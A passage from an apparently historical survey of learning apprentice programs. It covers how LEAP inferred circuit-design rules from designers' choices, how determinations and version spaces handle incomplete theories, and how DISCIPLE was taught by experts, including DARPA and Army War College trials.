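A new implementation rule never makes an old one wrong. Two ORs and an AND will still compute this function no matter how many other circuits LEAP learns. LEAP can therefore add a rule after an override without rechecking the others, and it can verify each circuit on its own.

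Control rules are less stable. Suppose a designer cares only about the number of transistors. A two-input NOR gate has one transistor for each input, plus a component that pulls the output up to the high voltage when both inputs are false. CircuitLab (2011) uses a resistor for this. Stiles (2004) explains in *NMOS Logic Design* that resistors are large and hard to make on a chip. NMOS designers therefore use another transistor instead, so each NOR gate has three transistors. A program that could compare only the designer's NOR circuit, which has nine transistors, and the version with ORs and an AND, which has 15, would rate the NOR circuit as the best.

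As a third option, a designer can wire the transistors for a and b side by side, do the same for c and d, and connect the two pairs one after the other. This makes a single gate whose output goes low only when each pair has a true input. The gate takes five transistors, including its pull-up. It computes the opposite of the required function, so it needs an inverter, which brings the total to seven. When LEAP learns this circuit, both older implementation rules remain correct, but a control rule recommending the NOR version as the smallest is now wrong.

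To prove that a choice is best, a program has to compare it with every alternative. The memory cell has eight applicable rules, so this takes seven comparisons. Each comparison can be large, because an implementation rule leaves smaller modules to be designed later, and their cost depends on those later decisions. If a design took three decisions with eight options each, there could be 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 finished circuits to compare.

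Even comparing the chosen circuit with every alternative might not reveal the designer's reason. A designer who had never thought of the seven-transistor gate could have chosen the NOR circuit because they believed it was the smallest. A program that included the gate in its comparison would reject that explanation as false, although it was the designer's actual reason.

The neighbouring modules can also change which option is best. For x AND y, the two inverters and NOR gate from LEAP's learned rule take two transistors more than a plain AND gate. But suppose x and y each come out of an inverter that serves no other part of the circuit. VEXED had a few rules for merging neighbouring modules, and one of them replaced two inverters in a row with a plain wire, as long as the timing still worked. The comparison then looks like this:

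| | Existing inverters | New module | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND gate | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Two inverters and a NOR gate | 4 | 7 | 3 |

The second option seemed to need two more transistors than the first, but it ends up using six fewer. A designer who foresaw this would choose it, but LEAP's training example would contain only the function, the input properties and the new module. If LEAP inferred from that example that this design is generally better for x AND y, it would be wrong wherever the inputs did not come from inverters.

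### When the NOR design is cheaper

With a complete theory of costs, a program could explain a preference much as LEAP explains correctness. Leave the seven-transistor gate and the neighbouring modules aside, and write C(F) for the number of transistors in the cheapest known circuit for F. The two designs for F AND G then cost:

NOR design: 3 + C(NOT F) + C(NOT G)

AND design: 5 + C(F) + C(G)

The designer's example gives 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 and 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. The proof that the NOR circuit is cheaper is the comparison 9 < 15. Tracing it back through the additions, as in the stacking example, gives the general condition:

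C(NOT F) + C(NOT G) < C(F) + C(G) + 2

| Function | NOR design | AND design | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a OR b) AND (c OR d) | 9 | 15 | NOR |
| (a AND b) AND (c AND d) | 9 | 15 | NOR |
| (a OR b) AND c | 8 | 10 | NOR |
| x AND y | 7 | 5 | AND |

In the second row, a and b feed a NAND gate, which takes three transistors, the same number as a NOR gate. So the advantage doesn't come from the ORs as such. The NOR design is better when the opposites of F and G take few enough transistors to build, which is common in a technology whose simplest gates all invert their result.

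The implementation rule lacked this condition. A proof about preference keeps information about cost, so it produces a narrower rule. That rule is also more fragile, because C(F) refers to the cheapest *known* circuit, and one new implementation rule can change the numbers on both sides of the condition.

### Four reasons for the same circuit

The calculation assumes that the designer wanted few transistors, but the choice fits other reasons equally well.

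The designer may have wanted speed. AND and OR gates each end in an inverter, so a signal passes through four simple gates in the AND version but only two in the NOR version. If each simple gate takes about the same time, the NOR version takes half as long.

Or the laboratory may already have had a tested layout for a two-input NOR gate, and a designer can build every other logic gate from NOR gates alone. In an exercise in the University of Vermont's *Transistor logic*, for example, students build an AND gate from three of them. Finally, the designer may have used NOR gates out of habit, perhaps one learned from a teacher.

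One example cannot separate these reasons, but another design problem might. Suppose the same designer needs the AND of eight signals and considers two circuits:

- **11 transistors:** one eight-input NAND gate (nine transistors) followed by an inverter (two).
- **13 transistors:** two four-input NAND gates (five transistors each) feeding a two-input NOR gate (three).

The first circuit has fewer transistors, but its NAND gate contains a chain of eight, and current has to pass through all of them. Course notes from Harvey Mudd College state that the delay inside a gate grows with the square of the number of transistors in such a chain, and recommend chaining no more than about four transistors of this type. The notes cover CMOS, a different chip technology, but its gates contain the same kind of chain. By that rule, this part of the delay is 8² / 4² = 4 times as long in the eight-input gate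 as in a gate with a chain of four. A designer would choose the first circuit to save transistors and the second for speed.

If the designer picked the second circuit, the ready-made layout and the habit would still be possible reasons, because that circuit ends in a NOR gate. A third problem could help test those reasons. For x AND y, the designer could draw a NAND gate and an inverter, which use five transistors, or follow the Vermont exercise and draw three NOR gates, which use nine.

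| Possible reason | (a OR b) AND (c OR d) | AND of eight signals | x AND y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest transistors | three NORs | 11 transistors | 5 transistors |
| Speed | three NORs | 13 transistors | little difference |
| Ready-made NOR layout | three NORs | 13 transistors | 9 transistors |
| Habit of using NORs | three NORs | 13 transistors | 9 transistors |

None of these problems shows whether the designer made the choice because of the ready-made layout or out of habit. Finding out would require changing the circumstances, such as by removing the layout from the library, or asking the designer directly.

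An apprentice that learns from normal use cannot set these problems. It has to wait until the designer happens to need the AND of eight signals, and by then other conditions may have changed. A different deadline, or a chip with plenty of spare room, could alter the designer's choice for reasons unrelated to the four in the table.

### Filling a gap with one example

LEAP also had only a partial theory of what circuits cost. A program with such a theory cannot complete a proof that one circuit is cheaper than another. In *Using Determinations in EBL*, Mahadevan (1989) proposed solving this problem with determinations, which are statements that some features fix the value of another feature, without specifying that value.

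Davies and Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, introduce the idea with two used cars. Bob's and John's cars have the same make, model, design, engine, year and condition. Bob's is worth about $3,500, so it is reasonable to conclude that John's is too. But if Bob's car is red, it does not follow that John's is. Both inferences start from one car and the same list of shared features, but only the first is justified, because we already know that these features determine a car's value and not its colour.

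Their definition, put in words, is that P determines Q if the following holds for every pair of values y and z: if any one object has P = y and Q = z, then every object with P = y has Q = z. Mahadevan and Tadepalli, in *Quantifying Prior Determination Knowledge Using the PAC Learning Model*, use the example of nationality and language:

1. The program holds the determination that nationality determines language.
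2. It meets John, who is American and speaks English.
3. It concludes that all Americans speak English.

The conclusion follows logically from the first two lines, so one example is enough, as in explanation-based generalization. But without the example of John, the program could not have deduced which language Americans speak. Davies and Russell contrast this with explanation-based generalization, which derives only what the theory already implies. A determination specifies what kind of fact is missing, and the example supplies it, so an apprentice can learn things that do not follow from its theory alone.

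Davies and Russell also thought determinations would be easier to get from experts than complete rules. A knowledge engineer can ask which factors go into a decision without asking what the decision should be for each combination. This would reduce the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, but only if experts can list the factors, and a designer who uses NOR gates out of habit may not think to mention habit.

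Choosing the factors is also difficult. Davies and Russell discuss the determination that a problem's exact specification determines its solution. This is safe, but it helps only when the same problem recurs. At the other extreme, "the chip technology determines the best circuit" would cover many problems but is plainly false. A useful determination must describe problems abstractly enough to cover new ones while keeping every feature that affects the answer.

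### From an override to a control rule

LEAP used a method that Mahadevan called PED and described as a general extension of explanation-based learning to incomplete theories that contain determinations. The program used PED both to learn control rules that rank alternative circuits and to extend its partial theory of circuit cost.

An invented case shows how a single override could serve both purposes. Suppose the theory contains the rule that the cheaper of two correct circuits is preferable. It lacks costs for individual gates, but it includes the determination that the chip technology and the gates in two circuits determine which circuit is cheaper. The designer then rejects the design with two ORs and an AND and draws three NORs.

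1. The program proves that both circuits compute the function. Correctness alone therefore cannot explain the choice.
2. It tries to prove that the NOR circuit is preferable. The rule about cheaper circuits would do this, but the program would first have to show that the NOR circuit is cheaper, and it has no gate costs to work from.
3. It finds the determination, which links the missing fact to the technology and the gates. The technology is NMOS, and the gates are in the two circuits.
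4. It takes the missing fact from the designer's choice. If the designer chose the cheaper circuit, then the NOR circuit is cheaper.
5. It generalizes. The determination mentions only the technology and the gates, so the program drops the signal names, the rest of the chip and the date. The new cost fact is that in NMOS, three NORs are cheaper than two ORs and an AND.
6. It completes the explanation from step 2 and turns it into a control rule: for a module that computes (w OR x) AND (y OR z) in NMOS, prefer three NORs to two ORs and an AND.

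The implementation rule dropped the ORs, but the control rule keeps them, along with the technology, because both affect the cost. The program can later use the new cost fact to explain other choices.

Step 4 is the weak point because it assumes the designer's reason to learn the cost. If the designer chose the 13-transistor circuit for the AND of eight signals because it is faster, the program, using the same theory, would still conclude that this circuit is cheaper than the one with 11 transistors. That conclusion is false if cost means the number of transistors, and the program could then use it to explain other choices. Implementation rules avoid this error because they do not depend on the designer's reason.

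A program that could count transistors would detect the contradiction, but the count alone doesn't determine a circuit's size. In NMOS, a designer has to make the transistors in a long chain wider to keep the low output voltage low enough. The 11-transistor circuit could then take up more of the chip than the 13-transistor one, so a designer who chose 13 transistors might have wanted a small circuit after all.

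If the theory included speed, the program would have two possible explanations and no way to choose between them from this one example. If the theory left speed out, the program would find only the explanation about cost. The second case is more worrying because nothing would indicate a problem.

### Designers who disagree

A determination also has to be true, and statements about people's preferences usually have exceptions. Mahadevan and Tadepalli analysed several weaker versions of determinations and calculated how many examples a learner needs with each to be nearly right with high probability, the same standard that Dietterich's formula uses.

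To apply their results to circuits, suppose ten yes-or-no features describe each design job, and the program has to predict whether the designer will prefer NOR gates. Eight of the features record purposes, such as saving power or reaching high speed, and a job can have several purposes at once. With an error limit of 10% and 95% confidence, these numbers of examples are enough:

| What the program knows beforehand | Examples |
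|---|---|
| Nothing | 7,128 |
| Jobs that share any purpose get the same choice | 86 |
| Jobs with exactly the same set of purposes get the same choice | 1,805 |

The second row needs very few examples, but the knowledge behind it is probably false. Mahadevan and Tadepalli show why with Giuseppe, who is both Italian and American. If people who share a nationality must speak the same languages, Giuseppe speaks the same languages as every Italian and every American, so all Italians and Americans must speak the same languages. Similarly, one chip that needs low power and high speed would force every low-power chip and every high-speed chip to have the same preferred circuit.

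The third row avoids this by comparing whole sets of purposes, but there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets, so it needs about 21 times as many examples. It still assumes that only the purposes affect the choice. That assumption is false too if two designers with the same purposes prefer different circuits.

One remedy is to wait for several examples before generalizing. Mahadevan and Tadepalli's "extended determinations" require this. For example, the program concludes that all Americans speak English only after it has examples of p different Americans who do, where p is a fixed number. With p = 3, one careless override could not produce a control rule. Mahadevan and Tadepalli proved that learning remains feasible as long as p is fairly small.

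Waiting protects the program against isolated exceptions, but not against a reason that many designers share and the theory omits. If a whole laboratory uses the same ready-made NOR layout, three of its designers will probably make the same choice. The program would then use their three examples to support an explanation based on the cost of gates, although the designers chose the layout because it was in the laboratory's library.

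### What LEAP relearned

In the 1993 experiment, LEAP relearned a significant part of the hand-written rules for Boolean circuits, where the domain theory is unusually strong. The experiment also revealed some limitations, which Mahadevan used to suggest further research on apprentices. The paper presented the work as a study of whether such programs were feasible.

Relearning a rule is weak evidence that LEAP recovered a designer's reason. A rule in a knowledge base records what its author considered correct or advisable, and a program can learn the same rule through different reasoning. In the invented example above, the program would learn to prefer three NORs whether the designer was thinking about cost, speed or the contents of the library.

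A better test of intent would compare LEAP's rankings with the choices designers later made, using problems where the possible reasons would lead to different choices. The AND of eight signals would be one such problem. The researchers could also ask each designer for a reason, although people's accounts of their own habits are not very reliable. The same test would work for programs that predict habits from statistics without any explanation, as some later apprentices did.

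LEAP could therefore explain why a circuit was correct much more easily than why the designer chose it. Explaining correctness required only the circuit, the specification and a sound theory, while explaining a preference required a theory that already included the factors the designer cared about, plus an assumption about which of them had decided the case. When both were right, LEAP could learn something its builders had never written down, such as which of two designs is cheaper. This was an advance on explaining correctness alone, and it may often have been enough for routine choices about circuit size.

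A wrong reason can go unnoticed as long as it leads to the same circuits as the right one. Suppose the designer drew NOR gates because the laboratory had a good layout for them. If the laboratory withdraws the layout, that reason no longer holds, but LEAP's control rule would still recommend three NORs because it depends only on the function and the technology.

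## How DISCIPLE learned by asking the expert to confirm reasons

LEAP had to infer a designer's reasons from a finished circuit, but DISCIPLE could ask the expert. It searched its knowledge for relations that might justify the expert's step, and the expert accepted or rejected each one. Kodratoff and Tecuci (1989), in *The central role of explanations in DISCIPLE*, describe the accepted relations as "(almost) sufficient conditions" for applying the step. LEAP had proved that its conditions were sufficient, whereas DISCIPLE usually had too little knowledge for a proof.

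The DISCIPLE project is a little older than the loudspeaker prototype that Kodratoff and Tecuci presented in 1987. The *Publications* list kept by Tecuci's research group, the Learning Agents Center, includes a February 1986 paper on DISCIPLE's rule learning.

### Complete, incomplete and weak theories

Tecuci and Kodratoff (1989), in *Multi-Strategy Learning in Nonhomogeneous Domain Theories*, assumed that a domain theory would be thorough in some places and thin in others. The program therefore had to judge its theory afresh for each example. They distinguished three conditions:

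- A complete theory fully describes every object and action in the example. For each action, it states what has to be true beforehand and what the action causes.
- An incomplete theory describes some of the actions, but other descriptions are missing or have gaps.
- A weak theory has only partial descriptions of the objects, and nothing on what the actions require or cause.

DISCIPLE used explanation-based learning when its theory was complete, much as LEAP did. When the theory was weak, it combined explanations with analogy and the comparison of examples. An incomplete theory was between the two, since the program could prove part of a step but needed the expert's help with the rest.

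Weak theories are common because experts find objects much easier to describe than actions. An expert can say that a glue is fluid, or that it sticks to metal, and forgetting one of these facts doesn't make the other false. An expert can also supply an example by doing the job. But to state what gluing requires, the expert has to think of everything that could stop it from working. The glue has to suit both materials, the surfaces have to be clean and dry, and something has to hold the parts together until the glue sets. Leaving out any of these conditions makes the description wrong, and an expert who always works with clean parts may never think to mention that they must be clean.

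Descriptions of objects are also easier to reuse. Lee and Tecuci (1999) explain in *Knowledge Base Revision through Exception-driven Discovery and Learning* that later versions of DISCIPLE imported them from existing collections of knowledge.

In his introduction to Informatica's *Multistrategy Learning* (1993), Tecuci argued that many real learners have more than one example but too few to learn by comparison alone, and some knowledge but too little for a proof.

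### Gluing a ring to a loudspeaker

One step in making a loudspeaker is attaching a ring to the chassis, the frame that holds the other parts. The expert reduces this to a simpler problem, which is to glue the ring to the chassis with mowicoll, a brand of glue. DISCIPLE has no rule for this and no description of what gluing does. It does have a semantic network, in which labelled links connect objects to one another and to their properties. A small invented network is enough to follow the method:

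| Object | Links |
|---|---|
| ring, chassis, dust cap, cone | is a solid object; part of loudspeaker |
| mowicoll | is an adhesive; glues ring and chassis; state: fluid |
| neoprene (a rubber-based glue) | is an adhesive; glues ring, chassis, dust cap and cone |
| scotch tape | is an adhesive; glues ring and chassis; state: solid |

The program first looks for relations among the three objects in the expert's step. It finds that mowicoll glues both the ring and the chassis, and that the ring and the chassis are both part of a loudspeaker. It then asks the expert whether each relation justifies the step. The expert accepts "glues" and rejects "part of loudspeaker".

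The rejection is very useful because nearly everything the expert glues in a loudspeaker factory is part of a loudspeaker. A program that only compared examples could observe the expert for months without finding any evidence that this relation was irrelevant.

DISCIPLE then replaces the ring, the chassis and mowicoll with the variables x, y and z, and sets up a version space. The lower bound covers only the expert's own case. The upper bound covers any three objects for which z glues both x and y.

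The program searches the network for other objects that satisfy the upper bound and proposes the same step with them. It finds neoprene and asks whether the expert could glue the ring to the chassis with it. The expert accepts. The lower bound must now cover both mowicoll and neoprene, and the narrowest class that includes them is "adhesive".

The program also proposes scotch tape, which the expert rejects. The tape is an adhesive, so even the lower bound covers it, and narrowing the upper bound would not exclude it. The program needs a new condition that mowicoll meets and the tape does not. It compares their links and asks the expert whether the step fails because the tape is not fluid. The expert agrees, so the program adds "z is fluid" to both bounds.

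Finally, the expert accepts a case with different parts, in which neoprene glues a dust cap to the loudspeaker's cone. This raises the lower bound for x and y to "solid object".

| Event | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Expert accepts "glues" | x is the ring, y is the chassis, z is mowicoll; z glues x and y | z glues x and y |
| Expert accepts neoprene | x is the ring, y is the chassis, z is an adhesive; z glues x and y | z glues x and y |
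| Expert rejects scotch tape | x is the ring, y is the chassis, z is a fluid adhesive; z glues x and y | z is fluid; z glues x and y |
| Expert accepts the dust cap | x and y are solid objects, z is a fluid adhesive; z glues x and y | z is fluid; z glues x and y |

The final rule is:

To attach x to y, glue x to y with z, provided that z is fluid and z glues both x and y.

The bounds still differ in wording. At the start, each variable could stand for one particular object, a class such as "adhesive", or anything, which allowed 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rules between the bounds. Neoprene cut this to 3 × 3 × 2 = 18, and the dust cap to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. But the remaining eight rules cover the same cases in this network, because everything that glues is an adhesive and everything it glues is solid. The program can use the simplest rule until somebody adds an object that some of the rules cover and others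 don't.

### Why the program guessed too broadly

The first upper bound was too general, since it allowed scotch tape. Kodratoff and Tecuci considered such over-generalization harmless, and even necessary, in a program that can question its user. A program that generalized less would have proposed only glues very similar to mowicoll, and without the example of tape, the expert would have had no reason to explain that the adhesive must be fluid.

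The guess is harmless only if the expert checks each proposal before anyone acts on it. Checking takes the expert's time, and if the program proposes too many absurd cases, the expert may stop paying attention before the useful ones appear.

### How the answers enlarge the theory

The network has no entry for neoprene's state, so once the rule requires a fluid, it no longer covers the neoprene case the expert accepted. Either the new condition is wrong or a fact is missing, so the program can ask whether neoprene is fluid and store the answer for every other rule to use. For the 1999 version, Lee and Tecuci describe a similar method that compares the objects in accepted and rejected cases, then adds the distinguishing feature to accepted objects that lack it.

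The conditions also partly describe gluing, since they require the adhesive to be fluid and to stick to both parts. In *Towards Friendly Concept-Learners*, De Raedt and Bruynooghe describe DISCIPLE as a program that learns the preconditions of actions as well as models of objects. The expert in the example supplied some of what gluing requires by answering a few questions about particular cases, without ever having to list the requirements.

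A complete theory would have contained this description from the start:

- Gluing x to y with z requires that z is fluid, z glues x and z glues y.
- It causes x to be attached to y.

DISCIPLE could then have proved that gluing with mowicoll would work. The goal is to attach the ring to the chassis, gluing does this, and three facts in the network show that mowicoll meets the requirements. Explanation-based generalization would have produced the same rule from this one example, without asking the expert about neoprene or tape.

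With the weak theory, the program learned a rule that did not follow from its existing knowledge. The drawback is that the rule depends on the expert's answers and on what the network happened to contain when the program asked its questions.

### What the expert confirms

By asking the expert to confirm reasons, DISCIPLE got a kind of evidence that LEAP lacked. If the designer of the NOR circuit chose it for its ready-made layout, a program like DISCIPLE could have found a link between the gate and the layout library and asked the designer whether that was the reason.

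DISCIPLE asks whether a relation justifies the step, and experts can answer yes without revealing why they chose that step. Mowicoll and neoprene both glue the ring. The expert may have used mowicoll because it was cheaper, because neoprene gives off fumes, or because a pot of mowicoll was already open. By accepting the neoprene case, the expert agrees only that neoprene would work, not that it would be as good. The learned rule therefore allows both glues and gives no help in choosing between them. LEAP's implementation rules also gave no help in choosing among options that would work.

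The way DISCIPLE asks may also affect the answer. People usually find it easier to recognize a reason than to come up with one, so a list of candidates can help an expert who would struggle to describe their own method. But the list can also lead the expert to accept a reason they did not have. Suppose the expert rejected the tape because it would peel off when the loudspeaker vibrated. If the program suggests that the tape fails because it is not fluid, the expert may agree, since the tape is not fluid and the explanation sounds sensible, and the program then records that reason.

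If the right reason isn't in the network, the expert has to volunteer it. Tecuci built this into a successor called NeoDisciple, described in *Cooperation in Knowledge Base Refinement* (1992). In NeoDisciple, the program and the expert work together on two problems that a program has great difficulty solving alone. One is the new terms problem, where the program's vocabulary has no word for a concept it needs. The other is blame assignment, or finding the piece of knowledge responsible for an error. For example, scotch tape differs from mowicoll in state, price and packaging, and the rejection alone doesn't reveal which difference caused it.

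DISCIPLE can also fail to show the expert a reason that is in its network. Suppose the factory wants to glue a paper cone, and mowicoll is a poor choice because it contains water and water warps paper. To find this reason, the program has to follow three links, from mowicoll to water, from water to paper and from paper to the cone. If each object has ten links, there are about 10 paths of one link from mowicoll, 100 of two and 1,000 of three. Most give no useful reason, so a program has to limit its search, and no expert would read a thousand suggestions. De Raedt and Bruynooghe listed "limited explanations" among DISCIPLE's problems.

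### When the expert accepts an incidental relation

If the expert had carelessly accepted "part of loudspeaker" as a reason, the program would have added it to both bounds. Since the program draws its new cases from the upper bound, every later case would have involved loudspeaker parts. The expert would have judged them all correctly without exposing the mistake.

The mistake would become apparent only when someone wanted to glue something else, such as a label to a shipping crate, and the program had nothing to suggest. Even then, the expert might just demonstrate the step again, and the program could learn a second rule for crates while keeping the faulty one for loudspeakers.

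A wrongly rejected relation is easier to notice. If the expert had rejected "glues", the upper bound would have had no conditions left, and the program might next have proposed gluing the ring to the chassis with a dust cap. So DISCIPLE is good at revealing a rule's missing conditions but poor at revealing ones that should not be there.

De Raedt and Bruynooghe also criticized DISCIPLE for having no means of recovering from errors. They designed CLINT, a learning module for apprentices, to improve on DISCIPLE. CLINT asks the user only whether particular cases are examples of the concept, and never asks for a reason. It starts with a very specific rule and drops conditions as the user accepts further cases. It also has a series of increasingly expressive languages for writing rules, and moves to the next when the current one cannot separate the accepted cases from the rejected ones.

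In the sample session, CLINT has to learn when two objects have the same colour. Its knowledge base contains each object's colour, weight and composition, but the first language allows only conditions that mention the two objects themselves, such as "x is a table". The user gives a table and a block as an example and accepts two more pairs. CLINT then concludes that any two objects have the same colour.

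The user points out a pair for which this is false. CLINT asks two questions to locate the faulty rule, removes it, and tries the second language, in which a rule can mention each object's colour but not compare the two colours. This also fails, so CLINT moves to the third language, which allows comparisons. The starting rule now includes the conditions that the colours are equal and that the first object weighs less than the second. After five more questions, CLINT has dropped the irrelevant conditions and kept the one about colour. The session took nine yes-or-no questions and about 50 seconds of computing on a workstation of the time.

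CLINT can therefore undo a bad generalization, even one based on truthful answers. But it cannot detect the error until it encounters a case that contradicts the rule, and in the session the user had to supply that case. It also assumes the user's answers are correct, so it is no better protected against careless ones.

CLINT would also have trouble with the relation that DISCIPLE's expert rejected, because if every object in the knowledge base were part of a loudspeaker, no case could show whether the rule needed that condition. DISCIPLE can settle this by asking the expert one question about reasons, if the expert answers correctly. A program could combine the two methods by asking for reasons first and reconsidering them when a later case contradicted the rule.

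### When the bounds never meet

The bounds in the ring example ended up covering the same cases, but this depended on the network. Suppose the factory adds molten wax, which is fluid and glues both the ring and the chassis, but which the network does not classify as an adhesive. Only the upper bound covers wax, so the program cannot decide whether to include it without asking the expert.

A rule with two bounds is still useful here. A case within the lower bound resembles cases the expert has accepted. If a case falls between the bounds, the program should ask before relying on the rule, and if it falls outside the upper bound, the program has no grounds for suggesting the step. Informatica's 1993 profile of Tecuci describes "plausible version spaces" as a symbolic way of representing uncertainty and lists them among the ideas that came from DISCIPLE. The bounds show where the program is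 unsure, but not how likely the wax is to work.

The word "plausible" is needed because even the lower bound can be wrong. The lower bound in the example covers every fluid adhesive that sticks to both parts, although the expert has judged only two of them. This generalization depends on the network containing every distinction that affects the result.

Suppose the expert really cares about whether the bond survives vibration, which the network does not record. Two more adhesives then become available, a fluid glue that turns brittle when it dries and a solid film that bonds when heated. Both stick to the ring and the chassis.

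| Adhesive | Fluid | Survives vibration | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| mowicoll | yes | yes | accept |
| neoprene | yes | yes | accept |
| scotch tape | no | no | reject |
| brittle glue | yes | no | reject |
| heat-bonded film | no | yes | accept |

The rule about fluids classifies three of the five adhesives as the expert does, and no condition in the program's vocabulary would do better without listing the adhesives individually. Lee and Tecuci call the brittle glue a negative exception because the rule wrongly covers it, and any narrower rule that excluded it would also exclude mowicoll or neoprene. The film is a positive exception because the rule wrongly excludes it, and any broader rule that covered it would also cover the tape.

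Tecuci's 1991 paper *A Multistrategy Learning Approach to Domain Modeling and Knowledge Acquisition* had already treated such exceptions as a normal result of an incomplete theory and a guide to improving it. The program could remove them by refining an existing concept or defining a new one.

Lee and Tecuci were developing methods for both cases. If the network has an entry for vibration but lacks the value for some adhesives, the program can fill it in by analogy or ask the expert why the brittle glue fails. If the network has no such entry, the program can describe the missing concept as one that covers as many as possible of mowicoll, neoprene and the film, and as few as possible of the tape and the brittle glue. The program then compares these descriptions across several rules and looks for a small set of concepts that would remove many exceptions at once.

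A program could produce many groupings of this kind, and most would mean nothing to a manufacturer, so Lee and Tecuci had the program show the most useful ones to the expert, who decides whether each corresponds to a real concept. The expert still has to work out what mowicoll, neoprene and the film have in common. Someone then has to record that shared property for the other adhesives in the network before the program can apply the corrected rule to them.

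## What happened when subject-matter experts taught DISCIPLE

During the 1990s, Tecuci's group applied DISCIPLE to several fields beyond loudspeaker manufacturing. Tecuci, Hieb and Dybala list inorganic chemistry, robot planning, geography questions and simulated military commanders in *Building an Adaptive Agent to Monitor and Repair the Electrical Power System*. Their program, DISCIPLE-OPS, learned to repair a satellite's power supply, using a simulator with two solar panels and six switches.

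In one example, a meter shows a low current in daylight, and the operator fixes the fault by resetting an open switch. DISCIPLE-OPS turns this into a rule with a lower and an upper bound. It repairs faults within the lower bound by itself, but asks the operator to confirm a repair that only the upper bound covers.

Larger trials followed when DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded the group under two programmes. High Performance Knowledge Bases (1997–1999) tested whether teams could build and update large knowledge bases quickly. Under Rapid Knowledge Formation (2000–2003), the group tried to let subject-matter experts with no training in building knowledge bases do the work themselves. The trials give good evidence that a taught program can perform well, weaker evidence that experts can do the teaching, and almost no evidence that the program reasons as its expert does.

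In the first year, DISCIPLE had to plan how a military convoy could get past obstacles such as damaged bridges and minefields. Boicu, Tecuci and colleagues report in *Disciple-COA* that DISCIPLE outscored the other teams' programs and its knowledge base grew by 72% during the 17 days of testing. But a knowledge engineer taught it, using army manuals and an expert's sample solutions.

### Finding the weakness in a battle plan

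The next task was to criticize courses of action, which are rough plans for a ground operation. Each consists of a map sketch and a text in restricted English. A new version, DISCIPLE-COA, looked for strengths and weaknesses under the US Army's nine principles of war, such as security and surprise, and its five "tenets", such as initiative. To assess the security of one plan, the expert and the program reason as follows:

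1. Security includes countering enemy reconnaissance, so consider that.
2. Is an enemy reconnaissance unit present? Yes, a unit labelled RED-CSOP1 is carrying out a screening task, which counts as reconnaissance.
3. Does the plan destroy this unit? No.
4. Report a weakness in security.

The program learns a rule from each reduction the expert supplies, as it did in the ring-gluing example. The group had previously written all the starting knowledge itself, but this time it imported and extended an ontology (a structured vocabulary of a field's objects and their features) that another team had built with the large knowledge base CYC.

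DISCIPLE-COA had hundreds of features to search, so it looked up rules it had learned from similar steps, searched for explanations like the ones behind those rules, and offered the most plausible first. The expert selected the correct ones or pointed to an object that the explanation should include. The program could not understand English, but it recognized names such as RED-CSOP1 in the expert's questions and answers and used them as hints. In step 2, the explanation is that the unit belongs to the enemy side and its task is a form of intelligence collection. Searching by analogy saves the expert time, but the program could keep suggesting a poor explanation that the expert had accepted early on.

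Upper bounds also became narrower. DISCIPLE-OPS had formed them by replacing every object with "something", whereas DISCIPLE-COA used the ontology to find which kinds of object could have the features in the explanation. RED-CSOP1 could therefore be generalized to any deployable military unit, but not to a bridge.

Rules could now have exceptions too. The weakness in step 4 depends on the plan having no action that destroys the unit, and an explanation can't express this because it is a chain of links that exist. The rule therefore has an "except when" condition, which blocks it if the plan contains such an action.

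### The DARPA evaluation

In July 1999, the company Alphatech ran an evaluation of four critiquing programs for DARPA. A team of military experts scored the programs' answers, giving 50% of the marks for correctness, 30% for justification, and 10% each for being clear to a lay reader and for citing sources. Suggesting improvements to a plan could earn an extra 10%.

| Program | Recall | Precision |
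|---|---|---|
| DISCIPLE-COA | 115% | 82% |
| Loom | 70% | 57% |
| Expect | 64% | 76% |
| CYC-based critiquer | 57% | 63% |

Recall is the total score divided by the number of model answers the evaluators had prepared. It can exceed 100% because a correct answer the evaluators had not thought of adds to the score but not to the number of model answers. Precision is the same score divided by the number of answers the program gave.

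This is the strongest evidence that a taught program can perform well, because outsiders set the problems and marked the answers, and the later rounds used plans the teams had never seen. The comparison with the other programs is less clear, because each team built a critiquer for part of the overall task, so the four programs may not have faced the same questions. In the later rounds, the teams also received the model answers after their first attempt and could then repair their programs and answer again.

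Tecuci, Boicu and colleagues explain in *Rapid Development of a High Performance Knowledge Base for Course of Action* that both developers and experts extended DISCIPLE-COA, so the evaluation provides little evidence about teaching by experts alone. The knowledge base grew by 46% in eight days and ended with 342 rules.

### Four officers at Fort Leavenworth

A month later, the group tested the teaching separately at an army laboratory in Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. Four officers with no knowledge engineering experience took part. They trained for three days, including about 16 hours on AI and DISCIPLE. On the fourth day, each officer taught a separate copy of the program, with a knowledge engineer present in case they got stuck. Each copy had the complete ontology, but the group had removed all the tasks and rules.

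| Principle of war | Average teaching time | Tasks learned | Rules learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 101 minutes | 14 | 14 |
| Security | 72 minutes | 14 | 12 |

The officers therefore produced eight or nine rules an hour, with little or no help. Afterwards, the program correctly identified 17 strengths and weaknesses in the three plans the officers had used to teach it, so the result doesn't show how it would have handled a new plan. Boicu and colleagues also don't report how many it missed.

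Much of the reasoning had been worked out before the officers began. The group had given them the chains of questions, answers and reductions for criticizing these plans under both principles, and had discussed the chains with them. The officers had to enter the steps, choose the explanations and correct the resulting rules. Tecuci and colleagues report the same totals for every officer, 28 tasks and 26 rules, as one would expect if all four were entering the same reasoning.

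In a questionnaire, the four officers rated the critiquer an average of 82% for how well it fitted their organizations, 76% for its likely effect on their work and 74% for usability. The sample was small, and the officers were not entirely outsiders, since a slide from the Learning Agents Center lists three of them as staff of the Battle Command Battle Lab, which helped organize the experiment.

### Agents taught at the Army War College

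For Rapid Knowledge Formation, the group chose a problem with less agreement about the right answer. The nineteenth-century Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called the main source of a side's strength in war its centre of gravity. It might be an army, a leader or the will of the people. US war colleges teach officers to find and attack the enemy's centre of gravity and to protect their own.

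*Collaborative Assistant for Rapid Knowledge Formation and Reasoning* (Tecuci, 2004) describes the general-purpose program DISCIPLE-RKF and DISCIPLE-COG, a version for center of gravity analysis. The analysis first lists candidates, then eliminates those that lack a critical capability. A leader, for example, must be protected, well informed, influential and irreplaceable, among other things.

The US Army War College used DISCIPLE in two courses from 2001. The developers call a program taught to do a particular job an agent. In the course "Case Studies in Center of Gravity Analysis", they had an agent learn from the instructor, and students then used it to analyse a war. Tecuci reports that the agents were useful but gives no figures.

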